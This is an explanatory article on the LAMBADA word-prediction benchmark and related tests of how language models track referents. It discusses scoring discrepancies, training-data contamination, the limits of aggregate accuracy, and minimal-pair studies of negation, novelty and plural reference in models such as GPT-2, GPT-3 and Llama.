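The score more than doubled without any change to the model. Sanh and colleagues left LAMBADA out of their main evaluation, partly because of these discrepancies. A reader who saw only the 18.7 percent and GPT-3's 86.4 percent would greatly overestimate the difference between the two models.

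Programs also differ in what they count as a right answer. A model may split "Flannery" into two tokens, such as "Flann" and "ery". Some programs require the model to predict both, while others supply "Flann" and require only "ery", which is far easier to predict. *tasks.py*, a file of test code for language models, scores only the last token. According to a comment in the file, it uses OpenAI's version of LAMBADA, and its scores should not be compared with scores on the original task.

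Even the same model can get very different scores on OpenAI's version. The published figure for the smallest GPT-2 is 45.99 percent. In *GPT2 Reproduce results with lm-evaluation-harness*, david5819, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reported that a widely used test program gave the same model 32.56 percent. The user's result on another benchmark was close to the published one, so the installation was probably fine.

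Nobody in the discussion explained the gap, but the most likely cause is the filter on common words. OpenAI's results table lists the largest GPT-2's filtered score, 63.24 percent, so the smaller models' scores in that table are probably filtered too. The filter raised the largest model's score by 10.6 points, and the gap here is 13.4 points. A difference in whether answers were scored by word or by token could explain the rest. A developer whose small model scores 40 percent in the test program could claim that it did better or worse than GPT-2, depending on which GPT-2 figure they cite.

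### Were the novels in the training data?

Because developers have often trained models on the Book Corpus, a model might remember LAMBADA's missing words instead of working them out.

Radford and colleagues looked for eight-word sequences that appeared in both the test passages and GPT-2's training text. Only about 1 passage in 200 had significant overlap. Excluding every passage with any overlap lowered accuracy from 63.2 to 62.9 percent.

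GPT-3's training data included two large collections of books, and the overlap was much greater. Brown and colleagues tried to remove test passages from the training text, but a bug made their filter fail on long documents such as books. They discovered this after training, when retraining would have cost too much. They then marked a test passage as overlapping if any 13 consecutive words in it also appeared in the training text. They found that 2,209 of the 5,153 passages, or 43 percent, overlapped, and they judged much of this overlap to be genuine contamination.

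The overlap seems to have made little difference to the score. GPT-3 got 86.9 percent of the overlapping passages right and 86.0 percent of the others, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Without the blanks, the figures were 78.5 and 77.2 percent. The passages without overlap might happen to be easier, which would hide an effect of memory. Brown and colleagues thought this unlikely because, across their benchmarks, they saw similar differences in small models, which have much less capacity to memorize text.

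Sanh and colleagues misreported this check, writing that 57 percent of the test passages had appeared in GPT-3's training data when 57 percent had not. They also suggested that GPT-3 outscored their own model, T0, partly because it had been trained on so much of the test. GPT-3's results don't support this, since it did almost equally well on the passages it had not been trained on. For T0, they found matches for just 15 of the 5,153 passages in the web text used for its initial training.

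These checks apply only to those models. The test passages and their answers have been on the web for years, so a newer model may have been trained on LAMBADA itself as well as on the novels. A high score is therefore weaker evidence when a model's training data is undisclosed.

### What researchers use LAMBADA for now

LAMBADA is now of little use for evaluating the strongest models, because scores are near 90 percent and human performance is uncertain by several points. It still separates small models, and researchers who train small models to try out a new design often need a quick test that requires no instruction training. Epoch AI calls it a concise and widely used signal of how well models use context.

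Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, give a recent example. They added a component to a language model that lets it copy a word directly from earlier in the text. For each new token, the model mixes its usual prediction with a copying prediction:

$$P(w) = (1-\lambda)\,P_{\text{usual}}(w) + \lambda\,P_{\text{copy}}(w)$$

The model sets $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, for each prediction, so it can copy a name and then return to ordinary prediction. To get $P_{\text{copy}}$, it gives every earlier position a weight and adds up the weights of the positions where the same token occurs, as Chu and colleagues' reading-comprehension models did in 2017. Unlike those models, which could only copy, this one can also produce words that have not yet appeared in the text.

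Godey and Artzi trained models of 1.7 billion parameters with and without the new component, in three designs that differ in how much of the earlier text each layer can use. The ordinary models scored between 42.5 and 44.5 percent on LAMBADA, and the copying models scored between 46.4 and 46.9 percent. LAMBADA scores rose by 2.5 to 4 points, more than on any of the other six benchmarks, while the average across all seven rose by less than one point. Godey and Artzi attribute this to LAMBADA's target word often appearing earlier in the passage, where the model can copy it.

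This is a sound use of the test, because the models in each pair had the same training text and scoring. But a model that gets better at repeating a name from the passage will score higher on LAMBADA, whether or not it gets better at working out whose name belongs in the gap.

Comparing scores across papers is still risky. GPT-2, which has slightly fewer parameters than Godey and Artzi's 2026 models, scored 52.7 percent in 2019 even without its word filter, but this doesn't show that it handles stories better. Their models learned from web pages selected for educational content, which probably contain little fiction, and the scoring may also differ. Wizwand's *word prediction* page, which collects benchmark results, ranks the OpenAI and standard versions of LAMBADA separately, with top scores of 71.4 and 65.6 percent. Large models from 2021 and 2023 lead two other rankings on the page, which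 don't specify a version, with about 87 percent.

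## Why can one accuracy figure not show which contexts a model handles?

Two models can have the same aggregate accuracy on LAMBADA, meaning the share of all test items answered correctly, and still differ greatly at tracking referents. If both score 86 percent on the same version with the same scoring program, one may fail on most of the passages that depend on coreference, while the other gets all of those right and makes its errors on other passages.

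Schuster and Linzen argued in 2022 that LAMBADA is too coarse to determine in which contexts a model tracks referents properly. A developer whose model scores 86 percent, for example, can't tell from that number whether its errors involve pronouns, negation or scenes with several speakers. LAMBADA had until then been the most extensive test of referent tracking in language models, and Schuster and Linzen still called it invaluable for monitoring overall progress.

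### What a score of 86 percent leaves open

The objection follows from simple arithmetic. Sort the test passages into kinds, so that each passage belongs to exactly one kind. If $w_k$ is the share of passages of kind $k$ and $a_k$ is the model's accuracy on them, the aggregate accuracy is

$$A = \sum_k w_k a_k$$

Many different sets of $a_k$ give the same $A$. To find out how different they can be, take one kind with share $w$ and accuracy $a$, and let $b$ be the accuracy on all the other passages together. Then

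$$A = wa + (1-w)b \quad\text{and so}\quad a = \frac{A-(1-w)b}{w}$$

Someone who has only the overall score doesn't know $b$, but it must lie between 0 and 1. If the model gets every other passage right, $b$ is 1 and $a$ has its lowest possible value. If it gets every other passage wrong, $b$ is 0 and $a$ has its highest. Since $a$ can't go below 0 or above 1 either, the limits are

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{A-(1-w)}{w}\right) \le a \le \min\left(1,\ \frac{A}{w}\right)$$

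Chu and colleagues judged that 21 of 100 LAMBADA passages required coreference. With $A = 0.86$ and $w = 0.21$, accuracy on those passages could be anything from 33 to 100 percent. A model that gets 86 of the 100 passages right makes 14 mistakes. If all 14 fall on the 21 coreference passages, it gets only 7 of them right, and if none do, it gets all 21.

Here are the limits for some published scores, with coreference passages at 21 percent of the test and names at 48 percent of the answers:

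| Overall score | Possible accuracy on coreference passages | Possible accuracy on names |
|---|---|---|
| 52.7% (GPT-2) | 0–100% | 1–100% |
| 76.2% (GPT-3, continuing the passage) | 0–100% | 50–100% |
| 86.4% (GPT-3, filling a blank) | 35–100% | 72–100% |
| 89.7% (PaLM) | 51–100% | 79–100% |

The lower limit on a model's accuracy for one type of passage stays at zero until its overall error rate drops below that type's share of all passages. To guarantee 90 percent accuracy on the coreference passages, a model would need an overall score of 97.9 percent, far above the 86 percent that Chu and colleagues' human annotator scored.

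These limits describe the most extreme cases, and real models with similar scores usually differ much less. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compares pairs of models with nearly equal overall scores on a large collection of English test questions. The median gap was 1.24 points between their totals and 4.70 points within subject categories, where the largest gap was 8.46 points.

Differences between kinds of item can be much larger within a single model. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a system that classified faces as male or female with 90 percent accuracy but misclassified 34.5 percent of women with darker skin and 0.8 percent of men with lighter skin. Language models have weak spots of this sort too. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), the open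 model DeepSeek-R1 Distill 32B does well in most areas of a machine learning test but ranks last among the open models in online and sequential learning.

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose publishing a second number, harmony, next to the average. Harmony runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a model does about equally well across the parts of a benchmark. They find the parts without human labels by grouping items for which the model's predicted probabilities are similar. They calculated harmony for 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, not including LAMBADA. When they then removed items that were too much alike, accuracy shifted significantly on benchmarks with low harmony and stayed about the same on those with high harmony. Low harmony is therefore a reason to distrust an average, but a developer would still have to look at the parts to find out where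 the model fails.

Statisticians have faced the same problem with elections. Duncan and Davis published the limits above in 1953, and Jiang, King and colleagues (2018), in *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification*, illustrate them with votes for Trump. An analyst knows what share of each precinct voted for him and what share of its voters are Black, but not how many of the Black voters chose him. The limits require no assumptions, but they are usually wide. Analysts can narrow them by comparing many precincts with different mixes of voters, if each group votes in much the same way everywhere or its vote changes steadily with the mix. Jiang and colleagues tried such a method on hundreds of datasets whose true answers they knew. Where the data passed their checks, the limits became about 45 percent narrower on average and still contained the true answer more than 97 percent of the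 time.

A researcher could try this with LAMBADA by testing a model on several sets of passages with different shares of names, but the assumption that its accuracy on names is the same in every set is doubtful. A passage ending in a name got into LAMBADA only if ten people failed to guess the name from the last sentence, so a model's accuracy on names is probably different in unfiltered passages. It is safer to separate the passages that end in names from the rest and count the model's correct answers in each group.

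### A hundred passages, sorted by what they require

Chu and colleagues labelled 100 passages from the development set by hand, giving each one or more labels for the minimum understanding needed to answer it. They then compared their human annotator's answers with those of their best neural network.

| What the passage requires | Passages | Network | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing that the gap needs a name, when the context has only one | 9 | 89% | 100% |
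| Simple speaker tracking: following who is speaking, but not what they say | 19 | 84% | 100% |
| Basic reference: matching the gap to something already mentioned | 18 | 56% | 72% |
| A single rule of inference about the story | 16 | 50% | 88% |
| A looser hint from events or dialogue | 20 | 40% | 80% |
| Coreference that is not trivial, usually a pronoun | 21 | 38% | 90% |
| Outside knowledge | 24 | 21% | 88% |
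| All passages | 100 | 55% | 86% |

One rule is that if someone leaves Y and goes looking for Z, then Z is not Y. A looser hint might be a customer asking where something is and a supplier replying that there is plenty of it. The outside knowledge can be as ordinary as knowing that explosions make noise.

The network's accuracy ranges from 21 to 89 percent across categories, which its overall 55 percent does not show. The person's results follow a different pattern, with coreference among their better categories (19 of 21 right). They did worst on basic reference, missing 5 of 18, although it is supposed to need only simple matching. Perhaps several words from the context would have fitted those gaps, and the person chose a different one from the novelist.

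The network may do poorly on passages that require outside knowledge partly because it can only pick words from the context. The context did not contain 13 of the 100 answers. Such answers often have to come from general knowledge, as "coffee" does in the breakfast passage, and the network would have missed them whatever it had learned about the world.

The 38 percent for coreference comes from 8 right answers out of 21. With so few passages, the network's true accuracy on this kind could plausibly be from 21 to 59 percent. It got 59 percent of the other passages right, and a gap that large would appear roughly one time in ten if coreference made no difference. There is better evidence that speaker tracking was easy for the network (84 percent, against 48 percent for the rest) and that outside knowledge was hard (21 percent, against 66 percent). There is also good evidence that coreference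 was harder for the network than for the person, who got at least 11 of the 13 coreference passages that the network missed.

The share of coreference passages is also uncertain. It could be from about 14 to 30 percent of the whole dataset, so for a model that scores 86 percent overall, the lower limit on coreference accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to 53 percent, instead of 33. Measuring a model's coreference accuracy to within five points either way would require labeling about 1,700 passages.

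The labels also overlap, with 127 of them for 100 passages. The formula for $A$ requires each passage to count only once, so it doesn't apply to this table. If the network misses a passage that needs both a pronoun resolved and a fact about explosions, the mistake lowers the scores in both rows. This probably happened often, since the passages the network missed had 1.4 labels on average and those it got right had 1.1. Someone else might also have labelled the passages differently, and the paper includes no second set of labels as a check. Chu and colleagues describe the looser hints as "amorphous" and admit that outside knowledge is difficult to define. They used the outside-knowledge label when they could write down the fact a reader would need.

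The table describes a network from 2017, and large language models may have different strengths. Chu and colleagues made their labels public, so anyone with a list of the passages that GPT-3 or PaLM got right could add a column for that model in a few minutes. Researchers seldom publish such lists. Burnell and colleagues cite an analysis in which only 4 percent of papers at leading AI venues reported their results in full. They want researchers to release the result for every test item, because others can add labels later. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that no one can judge what a benchmark measures without such data, and introduces OpenEval, an archive of 10 million model responses to 155,000 test items.

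### How much of an improvement comes from names?

Hoang and colleagues sorted the whole development set into categories that need no human judgement. They picked out the passages whose answer is a name, then separated speakers' names, as in "said Gabriel", from names inside a quotation, as in "don't apologize for me, Julie".

| Passages | Basic reader | With help on people | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
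| All | 56.0% | 60.2% | 4.2 |
| Answer is a name | 75.2% | 82.0% | 6.8 |
| Answer names the speaker | 74.8% | 83.0% | 8.2 |
| Answer is a name inside a quotation | 73.3% | 81.7% | 8.4 |

Accuracy rose most in the passages with dialogue, where guesses about who is speaking should be most useful.

The formula for $A$ gives a rough idea of how much names contributed to the overall gain, because Hoang and colleagues don't report how many of the answers were names. If the share was 48 percent, as in LAMBADA as a whole, names account for $0.48 \times 6.8 \approx 3.3$ of the 4.2 points, or almost four fifths, and accuracy on the other answers rose only from about 38 to 40 percent. Names would account for about two thirds of the gain if they were 40 percent of the answers, and about nine tenths if they were 55 percent.

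The total also depends on the mix of passages. With the same accuracy on each kind of answer, the basic reader would score about 46 percent instead of 56 if only 20 percent of the answers were names. Burnell and colleagues make this point about the face classifier, whose accuracy would rise sharply if its testers used only light-skinned faces.

Toshniwal (2022), in *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking*, sorted LAMBADA results by part of speech. Toshniwal trained one copy of GPT-2 on ordinary passages from novels and another on passages to which a separate program had added coreference notes. The notes followed some of the referring expressions and gave, in brackets, an earlier expression for the same referent. The copy trained with notes scored 61.3 percent on LAMBADA, and the other scored 59.1 percent. The gains from the notes were clearest on common nouns and names,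 which Toshniwal took as evidence of better referent tracking.

Text full of repeated mentions may teach a model to track referents, but it may also just make the model more likely to repeat people's names. Either change would raise the score. Some of the sample predictions suggest the second possibility. One passage is a conversation about expensive horses and Jenny, the young lady who looks after them, and it ends with a speaker admitting to not knowing too much about ___. The copy trained without notes correctly answered "horses", while the one trained with notes answered "Jenny". The average probability (a geometric mean) of the right word was about 22 percent for both copies, which suggests that the notes made some passages easier and others harder.

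Small overall gains are even harder to interpret. In *Neural Models for Reasoning over Multiple Mentions using Coreference*, Dhingra, Jin and colleagues (2018) built a network that passes information directly from one mention of a referent to the next. It scored 55.7 percent on LAMBADA, compared with 54.0 percent for an ordinary version. They noted that the passages require several types of reasoning and that their method addresses only one. Accuracy on the 21 percent of passages that need coreference rose by about 8 points if the whole gain came from them, but by less than 2 if the gain was spread evenly across all passages.

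Stylianou and Vlahavas (2021) report a still smaller gain in *CoreLM*. They gave GPT-2 an extra layer for information about referents, and its score rose from 46.7 to 48.1 percent. Adding labels that show which expressions in each test passage corefer raised the score by only 0.28 points more, which was not statistically significant. They suggest that the labels were of little use because the passages are short enough for GPT-2 to process whole. But if the labels helped only with coreference passages, accuracy on those could have risen by 1.3 points, and a test of this size would be unlikely to detect that. The overall score can't show whether the labels were of little use everywhere or helped only with those passages.

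### Tracking or copying?

Suppose someone labelled every passage in the test set by what a person would need to work out, and a model got 90 percent of the coreference passages right. This subgroup accuracy, the share of right answers within one kind of passage, wouldn't show that the model had linked the right expressions, because it may have arrived at the same word in another way.

Names are especially easy to get right without tracking anyone. In 9 of Chu and colleagues' 100 passages, the missing word must clearly be a name and the context has only one. If about 48 of the 100 answers are names, a program that copies any name from the context will be right in nearly a fifth of those cases. In other passages, a model can favour the most frequent name, the most recent one or one that comes after "said". None of these cues is very reliable alone, but a network can learn to combine them.

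In a natural passage, the right name often differs from the wrong ones in several of these ways at once, and there is no matching passage where those differences point to a different name. To separate tracking from copying, researchers need a minimal pair, two test items that differ only in the feature under study.

In one passage that Toshniwal prints, a crew in space needs help from two women, Fawn and Stella. The caller asks, "Stella? You there?", gets an answer, tells her to suit up, and asks whether they have both done a space walk. The passage ends with "I'm strictly a girl who keeps both feet on the ground," said ___. The answer is Stella, because she is the one talking to the caller. The GPT-2 model trained without notes answered "Fawn", and the one trained with notes answered "Stella". But Stella is also the last name before the gap and the only one that appears twice, so the model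 trained with notes may have just copied the name.

The simplest edit is to change the caller's words to "Fawn? You there?" The answer is then Fawn, but so are the last name and the most frequent name, and a model that copies either will get both versions right. A better edit is to put both names into the caller's question and have the woman reply, "Not since breakfast." Each name then appears twice, and the question can take four forms:

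| The caller asks | Right answer | Copying the last name | Always answering "Stella" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stella, have you seen Fawn?" | Stella | wrong | right |
| "Fawn, have you seen Stella?" | Fawn | wrong | wrong |
| "Have you seen Fawn, Stella?" | Stella | right | right |
| "Have you seen Stella, Fawn?" | Fawn | right | wrong |

The rest of the passage stays the same. Copying the last name mentioned gets two of the four answers right, and so does always giving the same name. A model that chose between the names at random would get all four right only one time in sixteen. To get all four right reliably, a model's answers have to depend on which woman the caller is addressing.

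Probabilities give a finer measure than right and wrong answers. For each version of the context $c$, a researcher can calculate

$$d(c) = \log P(\text{Stella} \mid c) - \log P(\text{Fawn} \mid c)$$

A model may give one name a higher probability regardless of context, perhaps because that name is more common in novels. This bias should raise or lower $d$ by about the same amount in all four versions, so comparing the versions largely cancels it out. If the model keeps track of the conversation, $d$ should be higher when the caller addresses Stella than when the caller addresses Fawn.

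Edits can expose failures that natural passages don't. Pandia and Ettinger, in *Sorting through the noise* (2021), inserted distracting material into texts that language models had seemed to handle correctly. The correct predictions often broke down, and which words the models relied on depended a good deal on similarity of meaning and on position. Dhingra and colleagues, working with short artificial stories, replaced the correct links between mentions with random ones. Accuracy fell sharply, which showed that the network benefited from links to the right referent and not merely from having more connections. Schuster and Linzen built minimal pairs to test referent tracking.

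### What a single figure is good for

A set of minimal pairs covers only the contrasts its designers thought of, whereas LAMBADA's passages contain whatever novelists wrote. In one passage, a woman tells a man that she was afraid of losing her baby, and adds that they hadn't exactly planned it. He replies, "Do you honestly think that I would want you to have a ___?" The missing word is "miscarriage". Paperno and colleagues point out that "abortion" would make sense but can't follow "a". The reader also has to supply a singular noun and work out what the man thinks the woman is implying. Someone designing a coreference test would be unlikely to come up with this passage, and it would be hard to put in a single category.

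LAMBADA was also cheap for its size, at about $12,400, and the people who guessed the words needed no training in linguistics. Sorting the passages takes more skill. Burnell and colleagues, who argue for detailed breakdowns, acknowledge that labelling every item is laborious and that choosing useful categories takes expertise.

They also warn that small groups can produce accidental findings. If a researcher compares two equally good models on seven separate groups of passages at the usual 5 percent significance threshold, there is about a 30 percent chance that at least one group will show a significant difference. The overall score has less of this problem because, with 5,153 test passages, a score of 86 percent has a margin of error of about one point either way. Even if someone labelled the entire test set, the margin for the coreference passages would be about two points.

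The total is therefore good for detecting broad improvements. A model that gets 3 points better at every kind of passage gains 3 points overall, while one that gets 10 points better at coreference alone gains only about 2.

A large enough rise in accuracy can rule out some explanations. From the smallest to the largest version of GPT-3, accuracy on plain continuation rose by 33.5 points. Improvement on coreference passages can't explain the whole rise, because going from 0 to 100 percent on them would add only about 21 points. Improvement on names could explain it, since names make up 48 percent of the answers.

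## Do models know when a sentence introduces a referent?

"John owns a dog" introduces a referent, the dog, while "John doesn't own a dog" does not. Schuster and Linzen found in 2022 that GPT-2 and GPT-3 usually responded to this difference, but became unreliable when a text mentioned both a dog and a cat and only one of them existed. Later tests found related weaknesses in newer, mostly small models. Nobody seems to have published results on the 2022 test for the leading models of 2025 or 2026, so its figures don't describe them.

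### Four contrasts

Schuster and Linzen built their test on four contrasts of the kind that Karttunen had described:

| Contrast | Introduces a cake | Does not introduce a cake |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative and negated | Michael baked a cake | Michael didn't bake a cake |
| Affirmative and "wants to" | Michael baked a cake | Michael wants to bake a cake |
| "Managed" and "failed" | Michael managed to bake a cake | Michael failed to bake a cake |
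| "Know" and "doubt" | I know Michael baked a cake | I doubt Michael baked a cake |

The continuation "It was the best thing at the picnic" is natural after any sentence in the middle column but odd after the sentences on the right.

For their first experiment, they wrote 16 situations like the one with Michael's cake and put each into all four contrasts, which made 64 items. They tested four sizes of GPT-2, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and the largest GPT-3 then available, with an estimated 175 billion.

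The obvious method is to check whether a continuation such as "It has a red collar" is more probable after "John owns a dog" than after "John doesn't own a dog". This can go wrong for a reason that has nothing to do with referents. A model may strongly expect one particular sentence after "John owns a dog", perhaps one that gives the dog's name, and so have little probability left for any other. Schuster and Linzen therefore added a control continuation, "It's not a big deal", which refers to no dog and can follow either sentence. If $R$ is the continuation about the dog, $N$ the control and $C$ the context, they calculated

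$$r(C) = \frac{P(R \mid C)}{P(R \mid C) + P(N \mid C)}$$

A model passes an item if $r$ is higher after the context that introduces the referent. Some invented numbers show how the control helps:

| | After "John owns a dog" | After "John doesn't own a dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "It has a red collar" | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Probability of "It's not a big deal" | 0.0005 | 0.008 |
| $r$ | 0.67 | 0.20 |

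On the direct comparison this model fails, since 0.001 is less than 0.002. On the relative one it passes.

GPT-2 and GPT-3 passed almost every item in three of the contrasts but did no better than chance on "know" and "doubt". Each contrast had only 16 items, so this result is rough. A model that passes 8 of 16 could have a true pass rate from about 28 to 72 percent.

It is also unclear that chance was a bad score there. Ten people per context chose which of the two continuations made more sense. Their choices followed the theory on every item for negation and for "managed" and "failed", but for the other two contrasts they often chose the continuation that was supposed to be odd. After "I doubt that Carla got a pet rat", many chose "It is very noisy at night", apparently because they took the noise as a reason for the doubt. After "Michael wants to bake a cake", some assumed that "it was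 the best thing at the picnic" was a mistake for "it will be". On "know" and "doubt", however, the models' results differed from the human ones item by item, and the five models agreed with each other on fewer than a third of the items.

A deeper problem is that the control continuation, though it fixes one flaw in the measurement, could let a model pass without connecting "it" to a dog. Suppose a model gives "It has a red collar" a probability of 0.001 whether or not the sentence before it is negated. If the model has also learned that remarks like "it's not a big deal" often follow negative clauses, the control's probability might be 0.0005 after the affirmative sentence and 0.008 after the negated one. Then $r$ falls from 0.67 to 0.11 and the model passes. A model could pass on "failed to" and "wants to" in the same way.

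### A dog and a cat

The second experiment puts two indefinite phrases into each context, as in "John owns a dog but he doesn't own a cat." The model has to give "The dog follows him wherever he goes" a higher probability than the same sentence about the cat. Both sentences follow the same context, so the test no longer needs a control. Associating negation with a non-referring "it" doesn't help the model, because neither sentence contains that "it".

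A model could still favour the dog without representing whether either animal exists, if it learned that writers seldom return to a noun that comes after "doesn't". Schuster and Linzen also included continuations that this strategy gets wrong, such as "The cat that he liked had been adopted by someone else." Here "cat" is the right answer because the sentence itself introduces a new cat, and "dog" would be odd because John already has his dog.

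Combining sixteen situations, four contrasts, four word orders and two kinds of continuation gives 512 items. This time people chose as the theory predicts on almost all of them, including those with "wants to" and "doubt", so the models' mistakes are easier to interpret than in the first experiment.

Every model did worse than humans. When the continuation referred back to the context, all the models except the smallest GPT-2 beat chance on three contrasts, but only GPT-3 did so on "wants to". With the reversed continuations, GPT-3 beat chance on every contrast, while most of the smaller models did not. On the negation items, the smallest GPT-2 tended to prefer the wrong noun, the one that already had a referent, which is what the shortcut would produce. GPT-3's success on both kinds of continuation is the best evidence in the study that a model was responding to the existence of a referent.

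### Getting all four orders right

Each pair of nouns appears in four contexts that arrange the same words differently. The table shows which animal the next sentence should refer back to and how well two crude strategies would do.

| Context | Right noun | Always "dog" | Always the nearer noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| John owns a dog but he doesn't own a cat. | dog | right | wrong |
| John owns a cat but he doesn't own a dog. | cat | wrong | wrong |
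| John doesn't own a dog but he owns a cat. | cat | wrong | right |
| John doesn't own a cat but he owns a dog. | dog | right | right |

Either strategy gets half of the items right. Schuster and Linzen therefore also counted how often a model got all four orders right, and the scores fell sharply. *LIEDER* (Zhu and Frank, 2024), which built on their study, reports that even GPT-3 got all four right only slightly more than half the time.

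Part of this drop comes from requiring all four answers in a set to be right. A model that is right on 85 percent of single items, with its errors scattered at random, gets all four right in only $0.85^4$, or 52 percent, of the sets. GPT-3's strict score of about half is well above the 1 in 16 expected from guessing. But if half of the sets contain at least one mistake, accuracy on single items can't be above 87.5 percent.

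The small models failed for a simpler reason: they often preferred the same noun regardless of who owned what. The smallest GPT-2 preferred the same noun in all four contexts in 52.3 percent of the sets, the next size up in 43.8 percent, and GPT-3 in 7 percent. Choosing at random for each item would give this result in 12.5 percent of the sets, so the small GPT-2 models had strong fixed preferences and GPT-3 was clearly using the context.

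GPT-3's remaining errors probably have something to do with the distance between the clause that introduces the referent and the continuation. Zhu and Frank reanalysed the 2022 results and found that the models were more accurate when that clause came second, right before the continuation. For example, they did better with "John doesn't own a cat but he owns a dog" than with the same facts in the opposite order. In Zhu and Frank's own experiment, people also preferred "the dog" to refer to a recently introduced dog, but this preference seldom led them to accept the wrong sentence.

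### What the models wrote by themselves

A model might assign a higher probability to the wrong sentence in a pair but never write either one, if both are very improbable. To see whether the errors mattered in practice, Schuster and Linzen gave the 256 contexts from the second experiment to GPT-3 and the largest GPT-2 and had each model write a next sentence beginning with "The". A linguistics student who didn't know the purpose of the study marked what each sentence referred back to.

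| Model | Referred to something the context had introduced | Referred to something it had not introduced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest | 43.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-3 | 52.3% | 21.1% |

After a text saying that Chris managed to knit a hat but failed to knit a bag, GPT-3 wrote, "The bag is not stuffed." GPT-3 made such errors as often as a model with less than a hundredth of its parameters, although the two models' settings for picking words also differed.

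Some of these sentences may have been acceptable. If Mary wants to get a rat, a writer can add that the rat would have to live in the garage, because "would" signals that the sentence is still about her plans. Karttunen's example of a letter that has to go by airmail is similar. The figures don't separate such cases from real mistakes, and no one asked people to continue the same texts. "The bag is not stuffed" is clearly wrong, but the true error rate is probably somewhat below 21 percent.

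A likely cause is that mentioning a thing makes its name more probable later, whether or not the thing exists. *When Context Misleads* (2026) found that language models gave a word a higher probability if it had already appeared, even in incoherent texts. "Failed to knit a bag" contains the word "bag", which would make "the bag" more probable later even though no bag was made. The same tendency helps on LAMBADA, because the answer usually appears earlier in the passage.

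### One dog or two?

Zhu and Frank extended the test to the number of referents. Their dataset combines two owners with a sentence about one dog or several:

| Context | "The dog is very cute." | "The dogs are very cute." |
|---|---|---|
| John owns a dog but Mark doesn't own a dog. | natural | odd |
| John doesn't own a dog but Mark owns a dog. | natural | odd |
| John owns a dog and Mark owns a dog too. | odd | natural |
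| John doesn't own a dog and Mark doesn't own a dog either. | odd | odd |

A reader needs to know four things to fill in this table. "The dog" requires that a dog exist (existence) and that there be only one (uniqueness). "The dogs" requires more than one (plurality). Each new "a dog" must introduce a new dog (novelty), which is Heim's rule for indefinite phrases.

They compared the probabilities that seven models gave to natural and odd combinations. Five were Llama models from Meta, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and two were OpenAI base models, babbage-002 and davinci-002. All seven almost always gave "The dog is very cute" a lower probability when neither man had a dog, and nearly always preferred "the dogs" when both men had one. This is good evidence that the models track whether a referent exists and whether there is more than one.

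The models had trouble with "the dog" after a text in which both men own one. They should give it a lower probability there than after "John owns a dog but Mark doesn't own a dog", but only the largest Llama 3 model did better than chance. People also had some difficulty, getting 75 percent of these comparisons right.

Zhu and Frank conclude that the models fail at novelty, treating John's dog and Mark's dog as the same animal. The models do seem sensitive to the requirement that "the dog" refer to a single dog, since they preferred it to "the dogs" when only one man had a dog. To test their explanation, the researchers changed the context to "Mark owns a different dog", and accuracy rose significantly. It also rose when they replaced the separate mentions of the two dogs with "John owns two dogs".

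Distance may also explain some of the errors. When both men own a dog, Mark's was mentioned more recently, so a model may link "the dog" to his. When only John owns one, it was mentioned further back. A bias towards recent referents would therefore favour the wrong answer, and the models did do better when Mark was the only owner, which puts the dog equally near in both texts. Distance can't explain why "different" helped, because the word leaves both dogs in the same positions. But "different" may also make a comparison of the two dogs more probable as the next sentence, which would make "The dog is very cute" less probable for a reason other than novelty. The evidence for a novelty problem is good, but that problem may not fully explain the results.

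Two things can also combine into one that the text never mentions. In "The engineer attached the engine to the boxcar and sent ___", they form a train, and people choose "it" more often here than when the engineer has detached the engine. *Can LLMs Detect Ambiguous Plural Reference?* (Dang, Nouwen and Poesio, 2025) found the opposite in three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 gave "it" an average probability of 36 percent after "attached" sentences and 51 percent after "detached" ones. When the text continued with "the" instead, the probability of a word for the combined object, such as "train", was 19 percent after "attached" and 5 percent after "detached". The model had apparently registered the combined object but not used it to choose the pronoun. The difference between 19 and 5 percent is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers kept only the "attached" sentences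 for which such a word was already among the likely next words.

In easier cases, the models grouped referents similarly to humans. All three gave "they" a higher probability after a waiter and a waitress than after a waiter and a customer. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (Dang, Nouwen and Poesio, 2026) found a similar preference for "them" when two referents are alike and joined by "and".

### Sensitivity to single words

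Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions*, tested six models on sentences with more complicated logic: four small Llama models and the same two from OpenAI. "Every farmer worked in the field" can't be followed by "He dreamed of the harvest", because "every farmer" doesn't introduce a single farmer for "he" to refer to. "He" is fine within the same sentence, as in "Every farmer worked in the field before he dreamed of the harvest". Moving the pronoun into a new sentence should therefore lower its probability more after "every farmer" than after "a farmer". It did on about three quarters of the items for the Llama models and on fewer for the OpenAI models, while people were almost always right.

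In one case, the models matched the theory but people did not. According to the theory, later sentences cannot refer back to the donkey in "If John owns a donkey, he beats it," so the text cannot continue with "He also feeds it." People preferred this continuation after the "if" sentence to the same one after a plain statement that John owns a donkey, perhaps because they read the continuation as still under the "if."

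Double negation was harder. "It was not the case that the farmer didn't own a cow" means that there is a cow, so the next sentence can call the cow "it." But two of the Llama models, both with 8 billion parameters, gave a next sentence with "it" a higher probability after the single negation "The farmer didn't own a cow." When the researchers put "In fact" in front of that next sentence, most of the models got the double negation right, but all six began to give it a higher probability after the single negation than after the plain statement "The farmer owned a cow." Adding "In fact" hardly changed people's preferences.

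Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that the models depend on particular words and do not apply a general rule. The way they scored the sentences makes it weaker evidence than it looks. They added up the surprise at every word of the continuation, including "In fact", which amounts to comparing

$$P(\text{In fact} \mid C) \times P(\text{it was away} \mid C, \text{In fact})$$

"In fact" is much more likely to follow a denial than a plain statement. That difference alone could reverse the result, even if a model judged the pronoun correctly. Scoring only the words after "In fact" would show how the model judged the pronoun.

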